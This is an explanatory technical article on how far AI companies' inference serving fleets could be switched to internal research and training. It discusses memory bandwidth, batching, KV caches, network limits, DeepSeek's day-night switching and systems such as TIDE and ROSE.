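# Can AI serving hardware be used for AI research? The technical limits on switching inference clusters to internal research

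## What serving and AI research each require of hardware

Companies that develop large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use very large numbers of specialized chips for two purposes. One is serving, or inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests. The chips that do this form a company's serving fleet. The other purpose is research and development, which covers training new models, testing ideas for better ones and, increasingly, running AI agents that write code and carry out experiments. The companies use much the same hardware for both. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing describes its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

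A company could therefore move a large number of chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing capacity, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, and that the company split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and inference. A complete switch would roughly double OpenAI's research hardware. Anthropic would gain less. It spent $8.95 billion on computing capacity in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and at most another 7% to serving free users. Moving all of that serving capacity to research would increase the capacity for research and internal use by about half.

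Doubling the number of chips doubles the research a company can do only if the added chips suit research, and companies choose their serving chips for serving. How well those chips suit research depends on a few properties of the hardware and on the kind of research the company wants to do. This is a technical question, separate from whether contracts allow the switch or whether it makes business sense.

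### Chips, servers and networks

The chips are accelerators, which are processors for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. They include graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The two speeds that matter are how fast a chip does arithmetic and how fast it reads numbers from memory. Most accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips closely connected to the processor.

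Nvidia lists its H100, introduced in 2022, with 80 gigabytes of HBM and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a comparison table from a chip-research firm, lists 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second. The H100 can therefore do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Most of what follows depends on that ratio, which grew for a long time. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

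Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so engineers spread them over several. A typical H100 server holds eight GPUs, joined by very fast links that Nvidia calls NVLink. A group of GPUs joined this way is called a scale-up domain. In newer designs the domain covers a whole rack, such as the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's NVL72 systems. A slower network connects servers or racks into a cluster. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second to other GPUs in its server but only 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second outside it, a ninth as much. In the current Rubin generation, links within the domain are still nearly seven times as fast by Nvidia's figures, at 3 terabytes per second compared with 0.45.

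SemiAnalysis' *Scale-up vs. scale-out networking* explains that accelerators gain most from staying inside one scale-up domain when they split each step of a calculation and so exchange results constantly, whereas sending whole requests to different servers can tolerate the slower network. A serving fleet can therefore consist of many separate copies of a model that exchange little data.

### Why writing uses a chip differently from reading

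A language model consists of numbers called weights or parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It answers a request in two phases. In prefill, the chip can process all the input tokens in parallel because the whole input is already available. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it.

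For each token the chip multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. (Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a selection of their weights for each token, follow the same rule for the weights in use.) To do this it must first fetch the weight from memory. If a weight occupies *b* bytes, then decoding for a single user does two operations for every *b* bytes it reads, so its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved, is

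2 / *b*.

With sixteen-bit weights, *b* is 2 and the intensity is 1 operation per byte. The intensity rises to 2 with eight-bit weights and 4 with four-bit weights. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so serving a single user of a sixteen-bit model uses all of the chip's memory bandwidth but only about a third of one percent of its arithmetic capacity.

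The remedy is batching. If the chip decodes for *B* users at once, it can fetch each weight once and apply it to all their tokens, which raises the intensity to 2*B* / *b*. Past some batch size, arithmetic replaces memory as the bottleneck. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts that point at 240 simultaneous tokens for Google's TPU v5e with sixteen-bit numbers; the same calculation gives 295 for the H100. The general rule is called the roofline model, and it says that attainable speed is the smaller of the chip's peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth times the intensity of the work. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this model to classify the whole field of AI chips.

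In prefill, the hardware applies the model's weights to many prompt tokens at once. A thousand-token prompt therefore acts as a batch of a thousand, and one user can keep the arithmetic units busy. In Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill, according to measurements in *FengHuang* (2025). However, *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for the two phases, found that very short prompts make prefill more sensitive to memory bandwidth and that large batches make decode more sensitive to arithmetic speed.

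Larger batches increase a system's total output but make each user wait longer. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a 30-billion-parameter model on sixteen TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of context per request. One decoding step takes at least 2.5 milliseconds with four requests in the batch and about 21 with 256. The larger batch raises the system's output from 1,600 tokens per second to about 12,000, but cuts each user's rate from around 400 to fewer than 50. A company with a service-level objective, a response time it must keep for its customers, often has to use batches well below the most productive size. An overnight evaluation has no such constraint, and Ma and Patterson note that batch or offline inference in general does not need low latency. The same chips may well therefore produce more tokens for research than they did for customers.

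A second limit remains however large the batch is. To write a new token, the model compares it with all the earlier tokens in the same conversation, using two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it computed for each of them. Recomputing these at every step would be very wasteful, so the chip stores them in the KV cache. All users in a batch share the model's weights, but each has a separate cache, which grows with the length of the text. In the standard design, the arithmetic intensity of the comparison with earlier tokens therefore stays at about 1 during decode, whatever the batch size.

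The cache also uses up memory that a bigger batch would need. Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta, needs 6.7 gigabytes of cache for one 8,192-token text. How To Scale Your Model calculates that eight TPU v5e chips running it could in theory decode about 200 tokens per second for one user and 790 in total for sixteen, when their memory is full. Even with unlimited memory, serving 240 users would raise the total only to about 960. A version of the model with a cache one-fifth the size would reach 4,500. Newer models have smaller caches, partly for this reason, but agents that work for hours on a codebase produce long contexts, which make the cache larger.

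### What training adds

Training also begins with a pass of text through the model. The system then measures the error in the model's predictions and works backwards to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error. These values are called gradients. A procedure called the optimizer uses them to adjust the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats with new text. Common optimizers store extra numbers for each weight, called the optimizer state, such as running averages of its past gradients.

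Training uses the arithmetic units much as prefill does. All the text is available from the start, the batches are very large, and the chip uses each weight many times after fetching it. Ma and Patterson describe prefill as similar to training and decode as different, which is why they consider GPUs and TPUs inefficient for decode. Their argument also implies that a chip that is good at reading long prompts already has the kind of arithmetic speed that training needs, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to move a serving fleet to research.

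Serving a model requires memory for one copy of its weights, which is 26 gigabytes for a 13-billion-parameter model at sixteen bits. Training the same model might take 140 gigabytes for weights and optimizer state, plus memory for the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

Training and serving also need different things from the network. When a training run is spread over many servers, each works on its own portion of the text, and after each step they combine their gradients so that all continue with the same weights. With a large model, this sends an enormous volume of data between servers for weeks. According to Ma and Patterson, decoding sends frequent, small messages, so the delay on each message matters more than the capacity of the link, while training supercomputers put capacity first. A network designed for one of these patterns may handle the other badly.

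Serving and training also differ in the numerical precision they need. Quantization means storing or computing with fewer bits per number, such as eight or four where sixteen was once usual. This suits serving because the weights no longer change and coarser copies often work nearly as well. In training, the optimizer makes many tiny corrections, and a coarse format can round them away. Much of chip makers' progress has been in low-precision formats. For the Rubin GPU, NVIDIA lists 50 quadrillion four-bit operations per second for inference (assuming the chip can skip some of the zeros in the data), 35 quadrillion for four-bit training, and 4 quadrillion at sixteen bits. A researcher who needs sixteen-bit arithmetic would get less than an eighth of the four-bit training rate from the same chip.

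Reinforcement learning, now a standard way to train models to reason and act as agents, combines inference and training. The model first attempts a set of tasks, such as programming problems. Each attempt, called a rollout, is ordinary inference. A checker then scores the rollouts, and a training step changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The training machines send the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, a step called weight synchronization, and the next round begins.

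### Five kinds of research work

These differences suggest a division of AI research into five kinds of work, by what each asks of the hardware.

| Kind of work | What the chips do | Inference only? | What usually sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own reasoning | Read code, papers and results; write plans and programs | Yes | Memory bandwidth, and room for long contexts |
| Evaluations and synthetic data | Run a model on test questions, or have it write text to train another model | Yes | Memory bandwidth, or arithmetic where the model only reads |
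| Rollouts | Attempt tasks during reinforcement learning | Yes, but a training system must supply new weights | Memory bandwidth, and the delivery of weights |
| Small training experiments | Train a model on one accelerator, one server or a few, to test an idea | No | Arithmetic, and memory for gradients and optimizer state |
| Large training runs | Train one model across many servers | No | Arithmetic, memory and the network between servers |

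Evaluations vary more than the table shows. A test in which the model writes a program and revises it is nearly all decode. A multiple-choice test may require only the probability that the model gives to each answer, which the chip can calculate in a single pass over the text, as in prefill. According to How To Scale Your Model, a surprising amount of language model research used to rely on such measurements alone, without generating any text.

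Communication needs distinguish small experiments from large runs more than model size does. The slow network between scale-up domains hardly affects an experiment that fits within one domain, and a domain of 72 GPUs allows a much bigger experiment than a domain of eight. A large run needs much the same hardware whether it is testing a new architecture on a thousand servers or doing the final training of a commercial product.

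### How labs divide their research compute

The value of a switched fleet depends on how much of each kind of work a laboratory has to do, and companies publish little about that. The firmest evidence concerns final training runs, which produce the models that companies release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of these runs at three companies and compared it with each company's total spending on compute for research and development (R&D). Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which also published their analysis.

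The estimated cost of each final training run is its chip-hours multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The chip-hours are calculated from the number of operations used to train the released model and an assumed fraction of the chip's peak speed. Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because a single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

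The rest of the money, roughly 77 to 90%, went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Not all of this work could run on modest hardware, because some experiments are themselves large training runs. Denain and Wu have no data with which to separate these from the rest. They also warn that they measured spending, which is a poor guide to the number of operations. Research tends to leave chips idle between runs, after failed jobs and during debugging, so a dollar spent on it probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

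*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario about the automation of AI research, gives a finer breakdown, but only as a forecast of how a leading AI company would use its compute from 2024 to the end of 2027. Dean estimates that in the last quarter of 2027, 6% goes to running the AI systems that do research (5 to 10% in his summary), 22% to synthetic data, 35% to research experiments, 20% to training runs, 13% to serving customers and 4% to monitoring. For 2024, he estimates only 4% for research experiments and 1% for research AIs. The share for experiments grows so much because, in the scenario, research labour becomes abundant and the compute to test its ideas becomes scarce. Dean therefore holds the share for research AIs at 6%, since more of them would have too little compute for experiments.

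Dean rightly calls this part of his work a best guess rather than an informed forecast. He expected the leading company to use about 30% of its compute to serve customers in 2025, while Epoch AI now estimates roughly half for OpenAI. His 2024 figures allocate ten times as much compute to training runs as to experiments. This seems inconsistent with Denain and Wu's results, but they define training runs differently. Dean includes attempts at a next-generation model, while Denain and Wu include only runs that led to a release.

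Dean's split is still useful as an illustration. Excluding customers and monitoring, 83% of the late-2027 budget goes to research. Agents and synthetic data, which are pure inference, take 28 of those 83 points, or about a third of research. Experiments take 42% of research, and training runs take the remaining quarter. Dean expects 95% of that training to be post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning, and a large part of it would presumably be rollouts. On these numbers, inference-only work could make up anywhere from a third to more than half of research, and experiments are the largest uncertain item.

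### Fungibility

Fungibility measures how well serving hardware substitutes for research hardware. It is the serving hardware's research throughput as a percentage of the throughput of hardware bought for that research. If a thousand serving chips complete 60 training experiments in a day and a thousand chips from a research cluster complete 100, the fungibility for those experiments is 60%.

The fungibility figure depends on the research work being done. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both do 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' table, but the H200 has more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. Suppose a company bought H100s for research and H200s for serving, then moved the H200s to research. In training experiments that keep the arithmetic units busy, an H200 would do about as much as an H100, so fungibility would be close to 100%. For agents that mostly decode,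 it could exceed 140%. If the network between the company's serving servers were slow, that would not slow down agents or experiments that fit into one server, but a training run across a thousand servers might spend most of its time waiting for gradients. Chips built only for inference, such as the one in OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), widen the range of possible figures further.

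An average over all five kinds of work would also hide the fact that serving chips can increase the amount of training without doing any themselves. They can take over the agents, evaluations and rollouts that now occupy training-capable chips, which frees those chips for experiments. The gain lasts until serving chips have taken over all the inference-only work. Under Dean's split for late 2027, that work might be a third of the research budget or more than half. Any further serving capacity helps only if it can train.

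## DeepSeek: the same GPUs serve by day and do research by night

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, has a serving fleet that can also train, and in early 2025 it used the fleet for both every day. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a notice in the company's GitHub repository, describes how it served two of its models, V3 and R1. Customers sent many requests during the day and few at night, so DeepSeek ran inference on all of its servers at the daytime peak and switched some of them to research and training at night.

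Each server holds eight H800s, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, V3 and R1 occupied 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average. The difference gives an estimate of what the fleet could spare for research on an ordinary day:

(278 − 226.75) × 8 = 410 GPUs

410 × 24 = 9,840 GPU-hours per day

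According to DeepSeek's model card, V3's full training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. Spare capacity of 9,840 GPU-hours a day would add up to one such training run in 283 days, or about 1.3 a year.

That comparison is rough. The 410 GPUs are an average over the whole day, but servers came free mostly at night. If all the spare hours fell within an eight-hour night, 1,230 GPUs would have been free at once. The calculation also assumes that every server not serving V3 or R1 was doing research, and that switching took no time. V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours cover the training of one model but exclude the experiments and other research around it, which Denain and Wu found to cost far more than final runs.

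The figure also counts only the GPU time not needed to serve customers. If DeepSeek had stopped serving, it would have had all 2,224 GPUs it used at peak, or 53,376 GPU-hours a day, enough to train V3 in 52 days. The nightly switch freed about 18% of those GPU-hours.

### Why the servers could change roles

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and that it deployed just over two thousand GPUs on the network it used for the training. The company's serving fleet peaked at 2,224 GPUs, which is close enough to suggest that these were largely the same machines. If so, DeepSeek was serving customers on a training cluster, and the fungibility of those GPUs was near 100% for every kind of research, almost by definition.

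DeepSeek also used the same number formats for training and serving. It did much of V3's training in FP8, an eight-bit format that, according to Zhao and colleagues, no open large model had used for training before. In tests on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy compared with the sixteen-bit format BF16 stayed below 0.25%. DeepSeek then served V3 and R1 with the same mixture of formats, using FP8 for matrix multiplications and BF16 for the core of the attention calculation, where the model compares a token with earlier ones. The speed that made the H800 good at serving these models was therefore useful for training them too. If a fleet gets its serving speed from four-bit arithmetic, that speed may not carry over to training.

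The third requirement was a fast network between servers. Each H800 has its own 400-gigabit InfiniBand card, which can send 50 gigabytes per second to other servers. DeepSeek needed this bandwidth for serving as well as training, because V3 is spread across many servers. A company that served small models could do without most of it.

### What a switch involves

The notice contains no switching procedure and no switching time, but DeepSeek's other publications describe many of the parts.

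Before a server can switch to research, the system that distributes requests stops sending it new ones, and the server finishes those it already has. Engineers call this draining. DeepSeek's models generated 20 to 22 tokens per second on average, so a 10,000-token answer took about eight minutes. Moving unfinished conversations to another server would shorten the wait. The new server needs only the text so far to rebuild the KV cache in one prefill pass. It may not have to rebuild the whole cache, since DeepSeek also keeps caches on disk. On the day of the measurements, 56% of input tokens were already stored there.

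The server then unloads the serving software and the weights and loads a research job. For training, this means reading the weights and the optimizer state from storage and connecting to the other servers in the job. DeepSeek reports a peak of more than 40 gibibytes per second for one server reading cached data from its file system, 3FS. At that rate, a server could fill all 640 gigabytes of its GPU memory in about 15 seconds. Starting the programs and connecting the servers probably takes longer. Even if the whole change took ten minutes in each direction, switching would use only about 4% of an eight-hour night.

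In the morning, the research job has to stop without losing its work. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how DeepSeek did this on an earlier cluster. The scheduler signals the job, which saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to continue, and notifies the scheduler that it is ready to stop. When GPUs become available again, the job loads the checkpoint and continues. Meanwhile, the server loads the serving weights and starts accepting requests.

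According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), DeepSeek routinely interrupts training jobs to keep its GPUs busy. This works well for ordinary training, where a checkpoint after any step holds the complete state. Reinforcement learning with agents is harder to interrupt, because an agent may work on a programming task for a long time, and part of its progress consists of files and running programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The program that ran the agent used to stop with the GPU job while the sandbox remained, and DeepSeek had to use a log of commands to get the two back in sync. Starting with its V4.1 model, DeepSeek runs both outside the pool of interruptible GPUs. When the job gets GPUs back, it reconnects and the agent continues.

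The system must also preserve the model's side of the conversation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a rollout service that saves the KV cache and a log of the tokens written so far, so that an interrupted attempt can resume. Some of these interruptions may have causes other than customer traffic, but a nightly switch requires the same mechanism. It lets rollouts and agents use hardware that the company may take back at short notice.

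Evaluations, rollouts and small experiments are much better suited to nighttime research than a training run that needs two thousand GPUs, because customers still occupy many of the servers at night. The large run would have to wait until the whole cluster switched to research, or adjust its size to the number of free machines.

### Why one model occupies many servers

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of weights, called routed experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token. Each of these layers also has a shared expert that processes every token. Even in its compact serving form, at one byte per weight, V3 occupies 671 gigabytes. This is too large for one of this fleet's scale-up domains, an eight-GPU server with 640 gigabytes of memory.

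DeepSeek uses expert parallelism, which means that different GPUs hold different experts. At each layer, the GPU that handles a token sends its intermediate result to the GPUs with the selected experts, and they send their outputs back. For prefill, DeepSeek uses groups of four servers, or 32 GPUs, with nine routed experts of each layer on each GPU. For decode the groups are much larger, at 18 servers, or 144 GPUs, and each GPU holds only two. (Both arrangements include 32 duplicate experts, which help to balance the load.)

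The decode groups are so large because batching is harder with many experts. The H800, like the H100, needs about 295 tokens in a batch to use its arithmetic units fully. In V3, an average expert receives only one token in 32, so the system would have to decode about 9,400 conversations at once (295 × 32) to give each expert 295 tokens. Each conversation needs its own KV cache. Zhao and colleagues give a cache size of 70 kilobytes per token, and caches in DeepSeek's service average about 5,000 tokens, so 9,400 of them would take up about 3.3 terabytes. That is five times the memory of one server, but well within the 11.5 terabytes of a 144-GPU group.

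A single copy of DeepSeek's model covers up to 18 servers, which exchange data at nearly every layer, unlike a serving fleet made up of many separate copies that hardly communicate. This also makes the nightly switch less flexible. If one server leaves a decode group, the group may lose some of the model's experts, so DeepSeek presumably has to release whole groups or rearrange the experts on the remaining servers.

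Other operators can build such a system too. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a version on twelve rented eight-GPU H100 servers that nearly matched DeepSeek's reported throughput. With 2,000-token inputs, each server processed 52,300 input tokens per second or generated 22,300 output tokens per second. DeepSeek's servers averaged about 73,700 input tokens per second, including tokens from the cache on disk, and 14,800 output tokens per second. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek measured real traffic on different chips.

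### How the small domain shaped the model

In practice, each H800 gets about 160 gigabytes per second over NVLink within a server and about 40 between servers. If a token's eight experts are on eight different servers, its data has to cross the slower network eight times. If several experts are on the same server, the data can cross to that server once, and NVLink can then pass it to the right GPUs.

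DeepSeek changed the model to guarantee the lower-traffic pattern. Zhao and colleagues describe a layout in which the 256 experts occupy eight servers, 32 on each. V3 may select experts from at most four of these servers for any one token. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers, but it means V3 cannot always use the eight experts it would otherwise select. In training, forwarding the data also occupied up to 20 of each GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the calculations.

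V4 no longer has the four-server rule, which was one way to cope with limited bandwidth between servers. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company instead redesigned how its software splits the work so that training stayed efficient.

A larger scale-up domain makes the problem much smaller. NVIDIA gives its 72-GPU rack, the GB200 NVL72, a bandwidth of 1,800 gigabytes per second for each GPU, counting both directions. One direction has 900, or 18 times as much as one of DeepSeek's InfiniBand cards. Zhao and colleagues calculated what this could mean for decode. They assumed that each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time and that each token goes to nine experts, with about 7,000 values per token, one byte per value on the way out and two on the way back. The time for one exchange is then

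3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes / bandwidth.

Each exchange takes 121 microseconds at the InfiniBand system's 50 gigabytes per second and 6.7 microseconds at the rack's 900. DeepSeek alternates between two half-batches, so that the GPUs can process one while exchanging data for the other, and each layer takes twice the exchange time. Over V3's 61 layers, a new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds on the InfiniBand system, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. On the rack, the limit is about 1,200 tokens per second.

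Neither limit is realistic, because the calculation treats communication as the only obstacle. DeepSeek's customers received about 21 tokens per second, a third of the lower figure, and Zhao and colleagues note that long contexts make attention the slowest part. The 18-fold difference is in the speed of a single answer, not the total output of the hardware. But for a research agent working through a long problem step by step, a faster answer may be worth more than a larger number of slow ones.

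The rack also matters for training. The layout with 256 experts on eight servers needs 64 GPUs, which would fit into one 72-GPU domain, so all the traffic between experts could use the fast links. If memory allows, a company that converts a serving fleet of such racks could test fairly large mixture-of-experts models, each on a single rack, even if the network between racks were poor.

### Large training without the fast network

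DeepSeek's published figures allow a rough estimate of what large training runs would lose if its serving fleet had the same eight-GPU servers but a much slower network between them.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million GPU-hours, so each GPU processed about 1,475 tokens per second. Each token goes to experts on up to four servers, which creates at most 84,000 bytes (4 × 3 × 7,000) of network traffic per layer. The backward pass roughly doubles that, bringing the total over 61 layers to about 10 megabytes per token, or 15 gigabytes per second for each GPU. The InfiniBand cards can deliver about 40 gigabytes per second, so DeepSeek had bandwidth to spare and could do most of the communication while the GPUs were calculating.

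DeepSeek's earlier cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, is a realistic example of a slower network. Each server had eight A100 GPUs, an older Nvidia model, sharing one 200-gigabit network card. That gives a server 25 gigabytes per second, and training V3 would need about 120, so with the same division of work V3 would train at roughly a fifth of its original speed. Without a usable network, DeepSeek could not train V3 at all, because training it takes more memory than one server has. If V3 needs as much memory per weight as the 13-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, its weights and optimizer state take up over 7 terabytes, the memory of at least a dozen servers.

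The figure of a fifth assumes an unchanged program, and engineers could do better. They could use pipeline parallelism, as DeepSeek already did in part, and give each server two complete layers with all their experts. About thirty servers would then hold the model and pass tokens along in a line. Only one intermediate result per token would move between servers, about 14 kilobytes in each direction. At V3's training speed, this comes to about 5 gigabytes per second each way, which a 25-gigabyte-per-second card could handle. However, servers at the far end of the line would wait for work at the start of each batch, and those at the front would wait at the end. Several such lines would also have to exchange gradients after every step. These are calculations rather than measurements, but they suggest that a slow network would make large training runs less efficient and harder to set up long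 before it made them impossible.

Fire-Flyer 2 shows that plenty of training needs little bandwidth. An and colleagues designed it in 2021, when many common models had fewer than a billion parameters. A model that small fits on one GPU, so the servers only have to combine their gradients. The cluster had 10,000 GPUs in two zones with few links between them. The scheduler allowed only one job at a time to span both zones, and arranged it so that only one pair of servers communicated between them. An and colleagues report that even jobs using all the servers ran efficiently. Researchers have since trained models over much slower links between distant sites by exchanging data less often.

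The network cost less than a tenth as much as that of a comparable cluster of Nvidia's standard A100 servers, An and colleagues estimate. An operator that wants to serve only modest-sized models has the same reason to economize on its network. But when large language models arrived, DeepSeek added NVLink bridges between the GPUs, and the servers it used for V3 had sixteen times the network capacity of those in Fire-Flyer 2.

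### Switching within a single job

DeepSeek's servers changed roles on a daily cycle, but reinforcement learning can require a change every few minutes, because many systems use the same GPUs to generate rollouts and then to train on them. Usually, no GPU starts training until all of them have finished their rollouts. A few rollouts take far longer than the rest, which leaves most of the GPUs idle.

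*TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time this wastes when training a seven-billion-parameter model to write database queries and an eight-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, each on two types of server. GPUs stood idle 13 to 30% of the time. Another 2.5 to 10% went to inefficient decoding, because only a few rollouts remained in each batch. Switching roles, which means moving one program's data out of GPU memory and the other's in, took only 0.2 to 3.6%.

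Their system, TIDE, starts training on some GPUs while others finish the slow rollouts. This does not change what the model learns from, because TIDE calculates the gradients for each finished group of rollouts using the current weights and updates the weights only after processing every group. When the number of unfinished rollouts on a GPU falls below a threshold, TIDE moves them to another GPU and uses the freed one for training. It sends only the tokens, and the receiving GPU recomputes the cache. A simple controller adjusts the threshold after every step, raising it until the training GPUs begin to run out of work and then lowering it again.

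On eight H200s, training ran 1.36 times as fast as in the usual arrangement for the database task and 1.16 times as fast for the mathematics task. One sampled step of the mathematics task took 595 seconds instead of 746. On four L40S GPUs, which have no NVLink and use slower memory than HBM, TIDE ran the database task 1.21 times as fast. A server can therefore change roles several times an hour with a model of this size, even without fast links between its chips.

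TIDE can switch quickly because it keeps the training state in the server's main memory while the GPUs generate rollouts. The test machines had 1.5 to 2 terabytes of main memory, whereas the Fire-Flyer 2 servers had 512 gigabytes. A serving fleet with little main memory would have to fetch the training state from storage at each switch or be limited to smaller models. Jacob and colleagues tested TIDE only within single servers. They expect larger gains at larger scale, where slow rollouts hold up more GPUs. But with a model like V3, the training state and experts would also have to be moved between servers, and their experiments did not include those transfers.

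## ROSE: sharing GPUs between user requests and research rollouts

DeepSeek's nightly switch depends on hours of low traffic. Demand also drops for seconds or minutes at a time, while the GPUs are still serving customers. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026 by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, describes a system that uses those short gaps by keeping two models on the same GPU. One model answers customers and always has priority. The other uses the leftover time to generate rollouts for a reinforcement-learning run in a different cluster.

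Rollouts are worth moving because they take up so much of the time in reinforcement learning. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which rollouts take from about 70% to over 90% of each training step. In the survey's own tests, which had shorter answers, the share was 49%. If the rest of the step has to wait for the rollouts, even instant rollouts would make a step only 3.3 times as fast at a share of 70%, and about twice as fast at 49%.

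### Why the GPUs cannot just change models

An operator that takes GPUs away from customers when traffic falls may not be able to return them quickly enough when it rises. In a 24-hour record of requests from Microsoft, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the day's average traffic, and in one five-minute window the busiest second had 4.2 times the window's average. Loading a model and starting its software takes tens of seconds, while customers expect the first token in well under a second.

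Gao and colleagues tried this approach with ServerlessLLM, a system designed to load models quickly. For a seven-billion-parameter serving model, the 99th-percentile wait for the first token, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, rose from 0.31 seconds without rollouts to 1.17 seconds with them. The limit was 0.5 seconds. The rollouts also took 31% longer than under ROSE because the GPUs kept reloading models.

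ROSE avoids this by holding both models in GPU memory during the rollout phase. It loads the research model once, from the server's main memory, in five seconds or less. Between phases, the research software stays dormant on the GPU, using up to 2 gigabytes of memory.

The operator has to install the research model on the serving machines in advance. This was practical in the cluster Gao and colleagues used, where 40% of the reinforcement-learning jobs for agents trained Qwen3-8B and another 19% trained Qwen3-32B. A lab that tests a new architecture every week would have to prepare its serving machines for each one.

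### Sharing memory

The two models store their KV caches in different layouts, and inference software normally reserves a fixed block of memory for one layout when it starts. ROSE instead gives each model its own continuous range of virtual addresses and backs both ranges with a shared pool of two-megabyte physical pages. It can then reassign a page from the rollout cache to the customers' cache without restarting either model.

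The rollouts need their own cache because an agent keeps returning to the same conversation. It issues a command, waits for the result and continues from a slightly longer text. Input made up 77% of all tokens for the 8B model and 86% for the 32B model. When GPUs were scarce, keeping the cache between turns increased rollout throughput by up to 3.4 times. Agents usually return within ten seconds, so ROSE keeps the cache for about that long and then frees it.

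ROSE also reserves some GPU memory, for example 20%, for bursts of customer traffic. When the customers' cache starts to use this reserve, ROSE immediately halves the rollouts' memory allowance and aborts the rollouts whose pages it takes. It does not raise the allowance again until the next training step, which keeps memory from moving back and forth between the two models.

A fixed half-and-half split did much worse. With the smaller models, the 99th-percentile time between output tokens was 1.49 seconds under the fixed split and 0.16 seconds when ROSE could take memory back from the rollouts.

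### Using the slack between tokens

Even 0.16 seconds was slightly over the limit of 0.15, so ROSE also controls when the GPU works on rollouts. The service-level objective has two parts, a maximum wait for the first token and a maximum interval between later ones. A customer's request has slack when the GPU could start its next step a little later and still meet the limit. For a request that is already producing output,

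slack = time of last token + permitted interval − current time − expected duration of next step.

If the permitted interval between tokens is 150 milliseconds, the last token came 40 milliseconds ago and the next decoding step should take 60, the GPU has 50 milliseconds to spare. ROSE calculates this for every active request and uses the smallest result. It admits rollout work only if the work fits into that time and leaves the memory reserve intact. On GPUs that do prefill for customers, it does the same calculation using the request's arrival time and the time limit for the first token. ROSE cuts long rollout inputs into chunks of, for example, 512 tokens, so that no chunk delays a customer for long.

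If a rollout makes no progress for about two seconds, ROSE drops it from that GPU and the scheduler sends it to another, either a dedicated research GPU or a borrowed one. The new GPU rebuilds the cache from the conversation so far. Most rollouts have time for such delays, since three quarters of them finish within the first 30% of the rollout phase.

The scheduler also chooses a GPU for each turn of a conversation, preferring the one that still holds the conversation's cache. This made rollouts 1.16 times as fast for the 8B model and 1.48 times as fast for the 32B model, compared with keeping each rollout on one GPU.

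### Sending only the weights that changed

After each training step, the borrowed GPUs need new weights, often sent over an ordinary Ethernet link between data centres. Qwen3-32B's weights take up about 64 gigabytes at sixteen bits each. Gao and colleagues found that a training step left more than 95% of the weights exactly the same, and for the 8B model the share stayed around 99% throughout training. They attribute this to reinforcement-learning algorithms' conservative updates. Rounding is probably another reason, since many changes are too small to alter a sixteen-bit number.

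ROSE therefore sends a list of the changes. If each entry needs four bytes for its position and two for its value, and 5% of the weights change, the list is 15% as large as the full model:

(0.05 × 6) / 2 = 0.15

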